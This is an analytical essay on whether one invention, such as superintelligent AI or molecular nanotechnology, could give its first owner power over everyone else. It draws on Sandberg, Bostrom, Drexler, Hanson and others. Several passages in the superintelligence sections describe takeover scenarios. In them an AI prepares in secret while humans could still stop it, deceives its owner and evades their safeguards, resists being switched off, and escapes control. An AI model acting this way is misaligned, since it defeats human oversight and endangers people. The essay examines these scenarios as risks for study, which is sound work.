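# Dominant technologies: could one invention give its first owner power over everyone else?

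## What a dominant technology is

A dominant technology is one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over all others. The first owner is whoever first controls a working version, whether a state, a company, a small group or a single person. The idea comes up mostly in arguments about the technological singularity, a hypothetical period of technical change so fast that it transforms or ends the human order. Writers on the subject usually name three candidates: AI far more intelligent than people, nuclear weapons, and molecular nanotechnology. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of products atom by atom with programmable machines called assemblers, some of which could copy themselves.

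Anders Sandberg, later a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a short and unusually precise statement of the idea in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson had asked 34 people to comment on the singularity as Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, had described it, and Sandberg was one of the thirteen who did. Vinge answered the comments, and a two-week debate followed on an open email list, as Hanson relates in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprinted Sandberg's comment as "Singularity and the Growth of Differences".

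Sandberg studied inequality between groups. He reasoned that if technical change builds on itself faster than knowledge spreads, the leading groups pull further ahead, and he asked whether the gap could grow until one small group dominated everyone else. A dominant technology is the extreme case, in which a single invention creates the whole gap at once.

### The four conditions

Sandberg did not stop at the definition. He listed four conditions that a technology and its owner must meet together, and each of them rules out inventions that looked formidable in their day. (The examples below are illustrations, not his.)

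A dominant technology must be practically unstoppable by any other technology. This is a strict requirement, because Sandberg counted "simple things like hiding and infiltration" among the technologies that might stop it. Poison gas doesn't meet it. German troops released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and Allied soldiers had crude masks within weeks. Bombing from the air doesn't meet it either, because people can shelter in tunnels.

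The owner needs a lead long enough to keep everyone else from building the same technology or anything that could compete with it. HMS *Dreadnought*, which the Royal Navy completed in 1906, made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany laid down its first ship of the same type the next year, and Britain had no way to use its lead to stop it.

The owner must also be able to detect rival projects. Software for breaking into computers fails this test. A rival team can write it on ordinary computers in a room that shows no sign of the work, so the owner would not know whom to stop, however good its own software was.

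Finally, the owner must be clearly willing to use the technology to reach dominance, even if desperate groups might retaliate irrationally. Between 1405 and 1433, Ming China sent fleets across the Indian Ocean that no other power there could match. Then the court lost interest and the voyages ended. It is uncertain whether the fleets could have built an overseas empire, but no emperor seriously tried to build one with them.

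Only the condition that the device be unstoppable concerns the device itself. The others concern who owns it, how far behind the rivals are, what the owner can see and what the owner wants. So "dominant technology" is a slightly misleading name, since the same device could make one owner dominant but not another.

A technology must also meet all four conditions to be dominant, and how hard that is depends on whether the conditions are independent. If, for illustration, each had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time. Believers in dominant technologies would argue that the conditions are linked. A sufficiently capable AI might do the watching, defeat the countermeasures and widen the lead, so that meeting one condition would mean meeting most of the others.

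Sandberg thought it unlikely that any technology would qualify as dominant. He thought nuclear weapons had failed to qualify because the United States could not control their development worldwide. He expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to follow earlier research and prototypes, with competing groups working on them.

### Singularity and superintelligence

The modern discussion of the singularity starts largely from Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. The 2013 reprint, *Technological Singularity*, attributes the change to technology creating entities with greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge thought might happen in several ways.

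The word "singularity" has since taken on many meanings, and Sandberg's survey *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine. They range from accelerating change to infinite progress in finite time, which few if any people find plausible. Sandberg found that the most important are accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence.

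His distinction between global and local singularities is more relevant to dominance. A global singularity is a broad evolution of the whole economy, while a local one is a sudden takeoff in the capability of one entity or small group. Dominance requires a local singularity, because if everybody's capabilities rise together, the world may change radically without anyone gaining unlimited power over anyone else. A person can therefore expect a singularity and still doubt that there will ever be a dominant technology.

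Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In a 1965 passage that Sandberg quotes, the statistician I. J. Good described much the same thing, which he called an "ultraintelligent machine". Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could design one better than itself. He called the resulting feedback an "intelligence explosion" and said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humanity need ever make.

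Superintelligence is an unusual candidate for a dominant technology. Unlike a bomb, which has one main use, it would produce further inventions, possibly including nanotechnology, and its owner's power would depend on what it invented.

A dominant technology in Sandberg's sense leaves its owner in charge. Michael Nielsen, a quantum-computing researcher whose comment More and Vita-More also reprinted, wrote of a "Dominant AI", meaning one that seizes control of all the areas in which human beings regard their own dominance as important. The people who built such a machine may be as powerless as everyone else. Nielsen doubted that intelligence brings a wish to rule, and remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. His doubt bears on the condition about willingness, because a superintelligence that no longer took orders would itself have to be willing to dominate.

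### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

People often confuse "dominant technology" with two related terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A decisive strategic advantage, the subject of a chapter in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. It is a position that somebody holds, and it need not come from one invention, because the "other advantages" could include wealth, territory or allies.

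A singleton is an outcome, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

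Singletons are a much broader class than conquerors. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine. Two other cases involve no first owner and no decisive invention. In one, all advanced cultures converge on the same values. In the other, a self-enforcing moral code spreads until everybody finds it prudent to obey.

A dominant technology is one possible cause of a decisive strategic advantage, which is one possible route to a singleton. In Bostrom's account of this route, an agency that gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in the fields that matter for its security. This is very close to Sandberg's condition about precluding rivals.

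The advantage may not lead to a singleton, because its holder may decline to use it. People, for example, are wary of staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that restrain human powers from exploiting such an advantage would not apply to artificial systems. If he is right, history's examples of restraint are weak evidence about what an AI would do with the same advantage, though they are still decent evidence about human owners.

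Sandberg's definition and his condition about willingness don't quite match. The definition seems to concern the power a technology gives its owner, while the condition seems to concern whether the owner will use that power to dominate. An unbeatable weapon whose owner has no ambition meets the definition but fails the condition. Sandberg probably cared more about what would happen to the world than about classifying weapons, and the condition is the better guide for that purpose. But a weapon that fails it only because its present owner has no wish to dominate offers limited reassurance, because its owner may change.

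### What dominance requires

Destroying others is easier than dominating them. A pathogen that killed everyone, including its makers, would be about as destructive as a technology can be but would give nobody any power. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it, and may require the dominant party to be invulnerable to both existing and future attacks. A destroyer has to succeed only once, while a ruler has to survive the first exchange of attacks, keep its factories and its own people working, and go on surviving for as long as it means to rule.

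Destruction is also easier than winning, so others may still be able to burn the first owner's cities long after they have lost any hope of winning. If they can, the owner does not have unlimited power over them. This is why Sandberg's desperate groups are a problem even if they are not strong or sane.

Dominance also depends on what rivals have. The EA Forum entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An ordinary modern army with rifles, artillery, radios and a steady supply of ammunition could have defeated any eleventh-century kingdom in battle. Today dozens of states have similar equipment, so the same army can at best defend a border.

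Whether a technology is dominant depends both on what it does and on what everyone else will have on the day the first working version arrives. Even a full description of an assembler or a superintelligence therefore can't settle the question. If the nearest competitor has a version almost as good, the first owner is in the position of a modern army today, whose rivals have similar weapons.

A large lead does not by itself give unlimited power. A lead here means the time by which the first owner is ahead of the next competitor. How much power it gives depends on how fast capability is growing. If two rivals grow at the same yearly rate *g*, and one is *L* years ahead, the leader is always (1 + *g*)^*L* times as capable as the follower. With growth of 50 percent a year, a one-year lead makes the leader one and a half times as capable, a common advantage for one army or company to have over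 another. With tenfold growth every year, the same lead makes the leader ten times as capable.

So people who expect very fast progress in AI can reasonably take a lead of a few months seriously, while people who expect slower progress can reasonably dismiss a lead of several years. But the leader would still have to turn even a tenfold advantage in some measure of capability into control over people, many of whom will be hiding, bargaining, or copying whatever the leader has. The formula also holds the lead constant, when it could grow through the leader's own efforts or shrink through theft.

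### The two positions

Some writers think a single project could gain power over everyone else. Bostrom, the most careful of them, named superintelligence and nanotechnology as the two most important technologies in his comment for Hanson's collection. He also suspected that the world after a singularity might not contain several independent competing agents. He later judged it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, though that forecast includes peaceful routes as well as violent ones.

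Sandberg is on the other side, and so is the philosopher Max More. In the comment that he and Vita-More reprinted, More argued that a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of others to change the world drastically, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. More had no doubt that human-level AI would come at some point, and Sandberg expected nanotechnology to develop fast, but they doubted that one owner would have such a technology to itself for long enough, or could do enough with it alone.

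The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, and much of it is about facts. One issue is how long a lead lasts once others know the technology is possible, and whether the lead grows faster than leaks erode it. Another is what everyone else could still do to the first owner with the weapons, hiding places and supplies they already have. It also matters whether the owner could find rival projects and stop them, and whether the rivals would wait if they saw this coming.

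## The case for superintelligent AI

The most detailed account of how one owner could gain power over everyone else involves superintelligent AI. In this scenario, AI becomes good enough to do AI research, its improvements make it better at that research, and it soon becomes far more capable than people. Its owner uses it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, then uses that advantage to stop anyone from catching up.

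The first half of this account is Good's intelligence explosion. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes a passage in which Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but later writers kept his argument and disagreed mostly about how fast the change would be. Vinge wrote in 1998 that he expected an extremely fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also commented for Hanson's collection, thought that a "seed AI", a program that can improve itself, might start out far less capable than a person and then improve uncontrollably in a fraction of a second.

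The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

### How AI could improve AI

Bostrom modelled the takeoff with a simple relation:

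*Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first, most of the effort comes from the project's engineers and from work the project can borrow from the rest of the world. At a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system becomes capable enough to supply most of the effort itself. After that, every gain in capability also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

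The outcome then depends on recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a system starts at level 1 and in each round gains its optimisation power divided by its recalcitrance.

| Who supplies the effort | Recalcitrance | Level after rounds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People, whose effort stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| The AI, whose effort equals its level | Equals the square of the level | 2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.2 |
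| The AI, whose effort equals its level | Equals the level | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| The AI, whose effort equals its level | Stays at 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| The AI, whose effort equals its level | Equals 1 divided by the level | 2, 6, 42, 1,806 |

In the third row, the AI improves itself but does no better than a team of people working at a fixed pace, because each step gets harder at the same rate as the AI gets more capable. Self-improvement alone therefore isn't enough to produce an explosion. In the fourth row, recalcitrance is constant and growth is exponential. In the last row, improvements get easier as the system gets smarter, and growth is faster than exponential. If the rounds are made shorter and shorter, the level in that row becomes infinite within a finite time, so at least one of the assumptions would have to fail before then.

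Exponential growth can be slow. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. The speed depends on the doubling time, which Bostrom thought might be as short as seconds in some scenarios if the gains came from better software, and longer if they required new computers or factories.

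The relation also has no agreed unit for intelligence. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one reader asked whether a computer that does twice as many calculations is twice as smart, or only smarter by some fixed amount. On the second scale, the exponential row of the table becomes a straight line. The relation helps show which assumptions lead to an explosion, but not how much power over other people a given level of intelligence would bring.

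Bostrom gave several reasons why an AI near human level might be easy to improve. If a project lacked only one key insight, the system might jump from below human level to far above it once somebody had that insight. People might also misjudge how close the system was. Yudkowsky pointed out that we think of the village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of a scale, though their minds are nearly the same compared with a mouse's. An AI could therefore look stupid for years and then cross the whole human range in about a month. Readers in the same discussion replied that a single missing insight rarely makes such a difference to a large project, and that Yudkowsky's point explains why fast progress might surprise people but gives no reason to expect it.

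Bostrom's other reason was that a human-level system might have unused resources available to it. He imagined an AI that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but fast enough to master the Library of Congress within weeks. If it ran on an ordinary personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware.

Later developments have weakened this part of the case. One of the readers asked in reply how a system could learn to read that well without having already read most of the internet, and the objection proved roughly right. Developers used very large computers to train language models on enormous quantities of text, including most of what was available, long before the models could do research. Some spare computing capacity remains, because the computers that train a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it.

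A newer version of the argument relies on the quantity of AI labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, may add another factor of three. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year.

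Suppose that AI does 1 percent as much research as people do, and that AI research grows tenfold a year while human research grows by 5 percent. Total research effort rises by about 14 percent in the first year, but more than fivefold in the third. MacAskill concludes that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. He expects the fastest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower gains where experiments are slow or expensive.

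### Do improvements get harder?

Hanson argued in 1998 that more effort doesn't guarantee more results, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas early, so further years of study add less. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades, yet chips kept improving at the same steady rate because designing them had become harder too. He also objected that a smarter or faster machine lowers the cost of some kinds of work only once, so output jumps but doesn't have to keep growing faster afterwards.

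Vinge himself suggested a severe form of this problem, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, a software system's maximum capability grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. If one step forward took a thousandfold increase in hardware power, the next step would take another thousandfold increase. Vinge didn't claim that the rule was true, but he thought it was the most likely reason a singularity might never come.

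More asked why human-level AI would be good at raising intelligence, when cognitive scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, have not managed it. The usual reply is that an AI, unlike a cognitive scientist, can be copied thousands of times and can experiment on its own code. More had partly anticipated this reply, noting that people can also divide a problem among many researchers, so speed would not be enough without better ideas about intelligence.

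Yudkowsky rejected all comparisons with schools and chips. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, asked him where his conclusions came from, if not from other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that they came from his own design for a seed AI, whose progress he expected to be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". Hanson's question was a good one, since nobody had a working seed AI to examine. The bottlenecks matter for dominance because a project stuck at one for two years could lose its lead to a rival that got past it sooner.

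I think the objection is strong against the fastest scenarios and weaker against the general idea.

Improvements can get harder without stopping the loop, because the effort behind them also grows. Whether the loop continues depends on how much further improvement each gain causes. If a 10 percent gain leads to another 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the gains add up to about 20 percent and the process fades out. If each gain leads to one at least as large, the process continues until something else limits it, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take.

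### Has the loop begun?

AI now does part of the work of building AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of this feedback process are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering.

How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Suppose, for illustration, that AI did a quarter of the work instantly, and the other three quarters took as long as before. The whole job would then take 75 percent of the original time, so research would go about 1.33 times as fast. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to take over half of the work and do it in no time at all. (The calculation leaves out extra projects that nobody would have started without AI.)

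By the same arithmetic, a small effect today is weak evidence against a large one later. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent it would go a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come when people had only a few tasks left. But those tasks may be the hardest to hand over, in which case AI's share of the work could rise quickly to a high level and stay there for years.

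The spread of coding agents therefore doesn't settle how strong the loop is. One would expect it early in an intelligence explosion, but also if programmers had simply acquired a very good tool.

### How intelligence becomes power

Skill at designing machines would not by itself give an AI power over people. Bostrom listed six kinds of task at which an AI might far exceed everyone else: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. An AI that excelled at improving its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other five.

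These abilities would support one another. Hacking could bring in money and information, and persuasion could recruit people to do physical work. Research could produce new weapons and cheaper ways to manufacture them. Bostrom believed in 1998 that superintelligence would fairly soon lead to nanotechnology, which would loosen the limits on production. The AI would use its skill at strategy to decide what to attempt first and what to hide. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret while people could still stop it. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's guide to that chapter, describes the last stage, in which the AI acts openly and might start by killing the humans to remove opposition.

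In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a country as decisive a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. His comparison supports a narrower claim than power over every other country, since the coalition defeated only one.

A closer precedent came up in *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion Katja Grace (2014) led on Bostrom's chapter about decisive strategic advantage. One participant pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others answered that European diseases had contributed greatly to the conquests and that large numbers of local rebels had fought on the Spanish side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied that an AI could find allies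 too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge afterward.

Kokotajlo's reply is good because an AI with human allies would not need an army of robots. But the conquest would then depend on people who could change sides. People today have also read many warnings about AI that manipulates its allies, whereas the Aztecs had no such warnings about the Spanish.

The size of the world economy is another obstacle. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would do the work of a trillion-dollar organisation, which is still less than the world spends on its armed forces. A ten-thousandfold rise would bring that to ten trillion dollars, roughly a tenth of world output. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize such a firm's assets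 than the reverse.

Another participant replied that the team wouldn't need half of the world economy, only the parts that matter most, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano allowed that something similar could happen if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then hold 90 percent. He considered this unlikely, especially if people saw the change coming.

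A superintelligent AI would also need physical supplies. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist who commented for Hanson's collection, thought that any group that rapidly advanced beyond the rest of humanity would still have to protect its necessities from those it left behind. Vinge disagreed because he expected superhuman beings to build their own infrastructure soon. The timing matters because an AI that depends on other people's factories for chips and power stations for electricity has to keep those people cooperative, frightened or unaware until it can replace them.

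### From advantage to singleton

Bostrom argues that an AI would be less restrained than people in using a decisive advantage. Human groups, he says, are held back because they dislike large risks, follow decision rules other than getting as much as possible, feel unsure of their position, fear betrayal by their own members, and are deterred by the drawbacks of a takeover.

An AI might be more willing than most people to risk what it has for total control, because it might value every unit of resources equally, particularly if it wanted something it could always use more of. Suppose that a power controls a quarter of the world's resources and can gamble them on a 40 percent chance of controlling everything, with ruin if it fails. If it values every unit equally, it should accept, because 40 percent of everything is more than a quarter. Most people value the first units far more than the last.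 If value rises with the square root of resources, a quarter of the resources is worth half as much as the whole, and the power should refuse any gamble with less than an even chance of success.

An AI might also have less internal conflict than any human government. Members of a junta have to worry that one of them will seize sole power, while copies of one AI could share the same goals. Copies with different instructions or experiences might still come to disagree.

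Nielsen doubted that a superintelligence would want to rule. He noted that people coexist with bacteria, and that both have a claim to be the dominant species on Earth. A superintelligence might likewise occupy a niche that people hardly use and have little reason to compete with them. Vinge found coexistence plausible, and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star. But he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might remain where people live.

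The more general reply is that an AI could take power without wanting to rule. In his 1998 comment, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. It would have nothing against people, but it would have a use for the matter they live on and a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Nielsen's argument works for an AI with modest aims that it can satisfy. It offers little reassurance about an AI whose aims have no natural limit, and it doesn't apply to an obedient AI whose owner wants to rule.

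### Who would be in charge?

Bostrom's comparison between AIs and governments raises a problem for the idea of a dominant technology. If the AI does what its owner wants, the owner's caution and scruples still restrain how it is used. They stop doing so only if the AI makes the decision itself, and then the owner has lost control. An obedient AI could still weaken another human restraint, because a ruler with automated forces would have fewer soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

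Good's 1965 remark about the last invention included the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge replied that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins. MacAskill lists two separate dangers, that AI may overpower humanity and that whoever controls superintelligence may take over. Rendall and colleagues describe the same alternatives in terms of international relations. A state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but an AI that escaped control might itself become "the hierarch".

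A takeover fits Sandberg's definition only if the AI's controller carries it out. If the AI itself takes over, its first owner may well be conquered before anyone else.

Unlike outsiders, an owner can inspect its AI, test copies of it in artificial situations, and limit what it can access. But the abilities that would make the AI useful against rivals would also make it dangerous to its owner. An AI that could persuade a rival's staff or break into a rival's computers could also persuade the owner's staff or break into the computers that run the owner's safeguards.

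A fast takeoff gives the owner the best chance of leaving rivals behind, but the least time to find out whether the AI will obey. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to be first could also lead competitors to cut back on safety. An owner could instead go more slowly, keep the system off outside networks and have people check each of its plans before acting on it. The AI would then have to work at the pace of a human organisation, much as More expected, and rivals would have longer to catch up.

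## The case for nanotechnology

A molecular factory would give its first owner power through the quantity of weapons it could produce. If it could build almost anything, including copies of itself, its owner could go from one machine to an arsenal in weeks, with no steel industry and hardly any workers. The owner would also not have to fear being controlled by the factory, because it would have no plans of its own.

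The engineer Eric Drexler made this case in *Engines of Creation* (1986). *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) added a letter about how his ideas had changed.

### How an assembler would work

Drexler's assembler is a machine smaller than a living cell that puts molecules where a program tells it to. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes his 1986 version as a miniature factory. Conveyor belts carry parts between tiny machines on a molecular framework, while arms on the outside build a copy of the device. An assembler of a million atoms could have as many as ten thousand moving parts of about a hundred atoms each.

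Bacteria already copy themselves at this scale from simple ingredients, but they can make only a narrow range of things. Drexler thought people could program assemblers to make far more, including computers and weapons. But he wrote in 1986 that molecular nanotechnology "will not be able to build everything that could exist", as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out.

### The arithmetic of replication

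Suppose that a one-kilogram factory builds a copy of itself every day, and that every copy does the same. After *n* days there are 2^*n* kilograms of factories, which is 1,024 kilograms after ten days and 1,048,576 after twenty. The factories would outweigh the Earth on day 83, so the doubling has to stop before then.

The table shows what the doubling would consume if each kilogram took 10 kilowatt-hours to make, a figure chosen only for illustration.

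| Day | Total mass of factories | Feedstock used that day | Average power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 tonne | 0.5 tonnes | 0.2 megawatts |
| 20 | 1,050 tonnes | 520 tonnes | 220 megawatts |
| 30 | 1.1 million tonnes | 540,000 tonnes | 220 gigawatts |
| 40 | 1.1 billion tonnes | 550 million tonnes | 230 terawatts |

The first twenty days look affordable. At a dollar per kilogram, which Drexler gives as a typical price for industrial feedstocks, the material for day 20 would cost about half a million dollars, and one mid-sized power station could supply the electricity. By day 40 the factories would need more material each day than the world's annual output of plastic, and over ten times as much power as humanity uses. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, and the factories would have to slow down if they couldn't shed it.

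Twenty days of doubling would still be enough to supply a war. A thousand tonnes of factories that can make their own weight in a day could produce a million one-kilogram drones daily.

But the drones would work only if assemblers built them with few enough errors. Freitas and Merkle describe an early type of assembler that floats in a liquid of feedstock molecules, which chemists would have to prepare by ordinary methods. It might make one error in every hundred million operations, so a device that took a million operations to build would have about a 1 percent chance of containing a fault. More mature assemblers might make one error in 10^15 operations. But a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so if placing each atom took one operation, about 50 billion atoms would be in the wrong place.

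Drexler's answer was redundancy. He imagined a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With one spare cable the bridge lasts about ten years, and with five spares it lasts over ten million. This works well against random faults, but spares don't help if they all share the same design mistake. Drexler therefore also recommended using several independent designs and testing them patiently. Such testing takes time, and an owner who skipped it to stay ahead in a race might discover a flaw only after copying it into a million factories.

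### Drexler's strategic argument

Drexler expected assemblers to have sudden military effects. Assemblers could become abundant within days, and their owner could immediately use them to copy existing weapons in better materials. New weapons might not take much longer, because engineers already understand how atoms behave and could design the weapons years before anyone had an assembler. Drexler called this "design-ahead" and concluded that the first state to make the breakthrough could rapidly create a decisive military force.

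He also thought nanotechnology would be better suited to ruling people than nuclear weapons. A bomb can only blast things, and even the most ruthless police force has no use for one. Tiny machines could watch people, drug them or kill them selectively. A state with assemblers and advanced AI would not need its population as workers, so it could survive a general strike.

Drexler also warned that replicators could escape and reduce the living world to dust, a danger known as "gray goo". Such a catastrophe would not give the replicators' owner power over anyone.

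Countries had kept a rough military balance despite being several years apart in technology, he wrote, but with fast replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He doubted that a ban would work, since ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, with no natural place to stop. So he wanted the democracies to stay ahead and use their lead to build "active shields", automatic defences that would work somewhat like an immune system.

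Drexler expected the leading power to use its temporary superiority to keep opponents from catching up. The shields would then have to stop only what an attacker could build in secret, rather than the output of half a continent. He also advised the democracies not to threaten any government's control over its own territory, so that rivals would see no advantage in attacking first. It is hard to see how the democracies could do both, because a rival's laboratories would be on its own territory, and a power that could shut them down would already control something important to the rival.

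The shields also depended on AI. Drexler imagined automated engineers that worked a million times as fast as people. Without them, the leader would have plenty of factories but would still have to wait for human engineers to decide what to build.

### Is a week's lead enough?

In *Total Nano Domination*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) examined the gap between making things and designing them. He imagined a hundred groups working on self-replicating nanotechnology, one of which succeeds a week before the others. Robert Freitas had calculated that some replicators could spread through the Earth in two days, so a week's lead seems more than enough to take over the world.

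Yudkowsky then rejected the conclusion because the winner would still need weapons or a means of surveillance, which would take a great deal of engineering. He thought that Drexler made cautious assumptions in his technical work about almost everything except debugging, where he assumed that a failed part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers already have complete control over every bit in a computer, yet they still need enormous effort to make the bits do what people want.

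Self-replication might also arrive gradually. A machine could make 50, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need an expensive computer chip from somebody else. If each one-kilogram factory in the earlier example needed one such chip, and suppliers could deliver only a thousand a day, the factories would double daily for ten days and then grow by only a thousand a day. By day 20 there would be about 11,000 of them instead of more than a million. Meanwhile, other countries would have machines almost as good, as well as their nuclear missiles.

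The essay is less confident than its title. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could develop gradually, without any state gaining a sudden advantage. He worried more about what would happen afterwards, once factories could make their own parts and power supplies. In today's economy, a laboratory that improves a battery by 50 percent has to wait for somebody to build a production line. If every army could rebuild its equipment within minutes, the same improvement could start an international crisis.

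He thought the danger would be even greater if computers could run uploads, which are working copies of human minds. At ten thousand times human speed, uploaded researchers would do about a year's work in an hour. If they used the first hour to become ten times faster, they would do more than ten years' work in the second. A one-day lead could become enormous. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, because he thought somebody would use such powerful computers to create a hostile AI first.

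Bostrom expected superintelligence to lead to nanotechnology, and in 1998 he thought the reverse was likely too. He thought nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than the human brain, and that the software might follow within a few years. Without superintelligence, he expected the design problems to be so large that several years would pass before nanotechnology made most things. AI has since advanced a long way on conventionally made chips, so it no longer seems to need nanotechnology for its hardware, though designing nanotechnology may still require AI.

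### An arms race without a winner

Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, agreed with Drexler that a large enough lead would be decisive. Insect-sized machines might disable a rival's missiles before the rival knew a war had begun. But he thought it implausible that any nation would get so far ahead.

Gubrud's main reason was cost. A country would have to spend a very large amount to gain a few years on its closest rivals, and countries that could not afford a crash programme might still develop nanotechnology not long after. Even a country with that lead would have to risk attacking a large nuclear arsenal, and Gubrud doubted that politicians would dare.

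He expected several nations to have assemblers at about the same time and to fear one another. If an assembler could copy itself in fifteen minutes, each generation a country fell behind would put it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in forces, so no government could safely wait to see what its rival was doing.

The same arithmetic limits how long the advantage lasts, because doubling stops when the materials run out. Suppose that two countries each start with one kilogram of assemblers and enough material to make about a million kilograms, but one starts two generations late. The leader has four times as many assemblers until it runs out of material after twenty generations, and the follower catches up two generations later. If each generation takes fifteen minutes, that is five and a half hours after the leader started.

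A leader in that position has a strong reason to attack immediately, or to seize disputed territory and its raw materials. Gubrud thought the danger would be especially great at sea and in space, where the two sides' machines would mingle and whoever struck first could hit everywhere at once. He concluded that rivals armed with nanotechnology could not keep a stable armed peace and would eventually need a shared system of international security.

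Drexler was not much more optimistic about peace. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a 1991 book he co-wrote, gives only "an apprehensive maybe" as the answer to whether people could prevent war. But an arms race that nobody can stop is very different from the first owner gaining power over everyone else. Gubrud's argument makes nanotechnology look more dangerous but less likely to be a dominant technology.

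### How much would cheap manufacturing change?

Robin Hanson questioned how large the economic gain would be. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he put manufacturing at about 15 percent of GDP and the physical capital used in it, such as machinery, at about 5 percent. Control over atoms promises direct savings only on that capital. If the capital became free and nothing else changed, the economy would save about a twentieth of its costs.

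The owner would need what Hanson called a "genie" factory to make the rest of manufacturing cheap. This factory would take any design, work out how to produce it, check the quality, dispose of the waste and recover from its own errors. That would require complete automation, and therefore AI far beyond what existed when he wrote. Hanson saw the genie factory as one of several futurist dreams that rest on underestimating how much every producer depends on others.

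The 5 percent figure is better evidence about living standards than about war. An army can lose because it has run out of shells, even if shells are a tiny part of GDP. The point about automation is stronger, because it applies to weapons as much as to furniture. But if AI becomes able to run a factory without people, the main obstacle Hanson identified will be gone.

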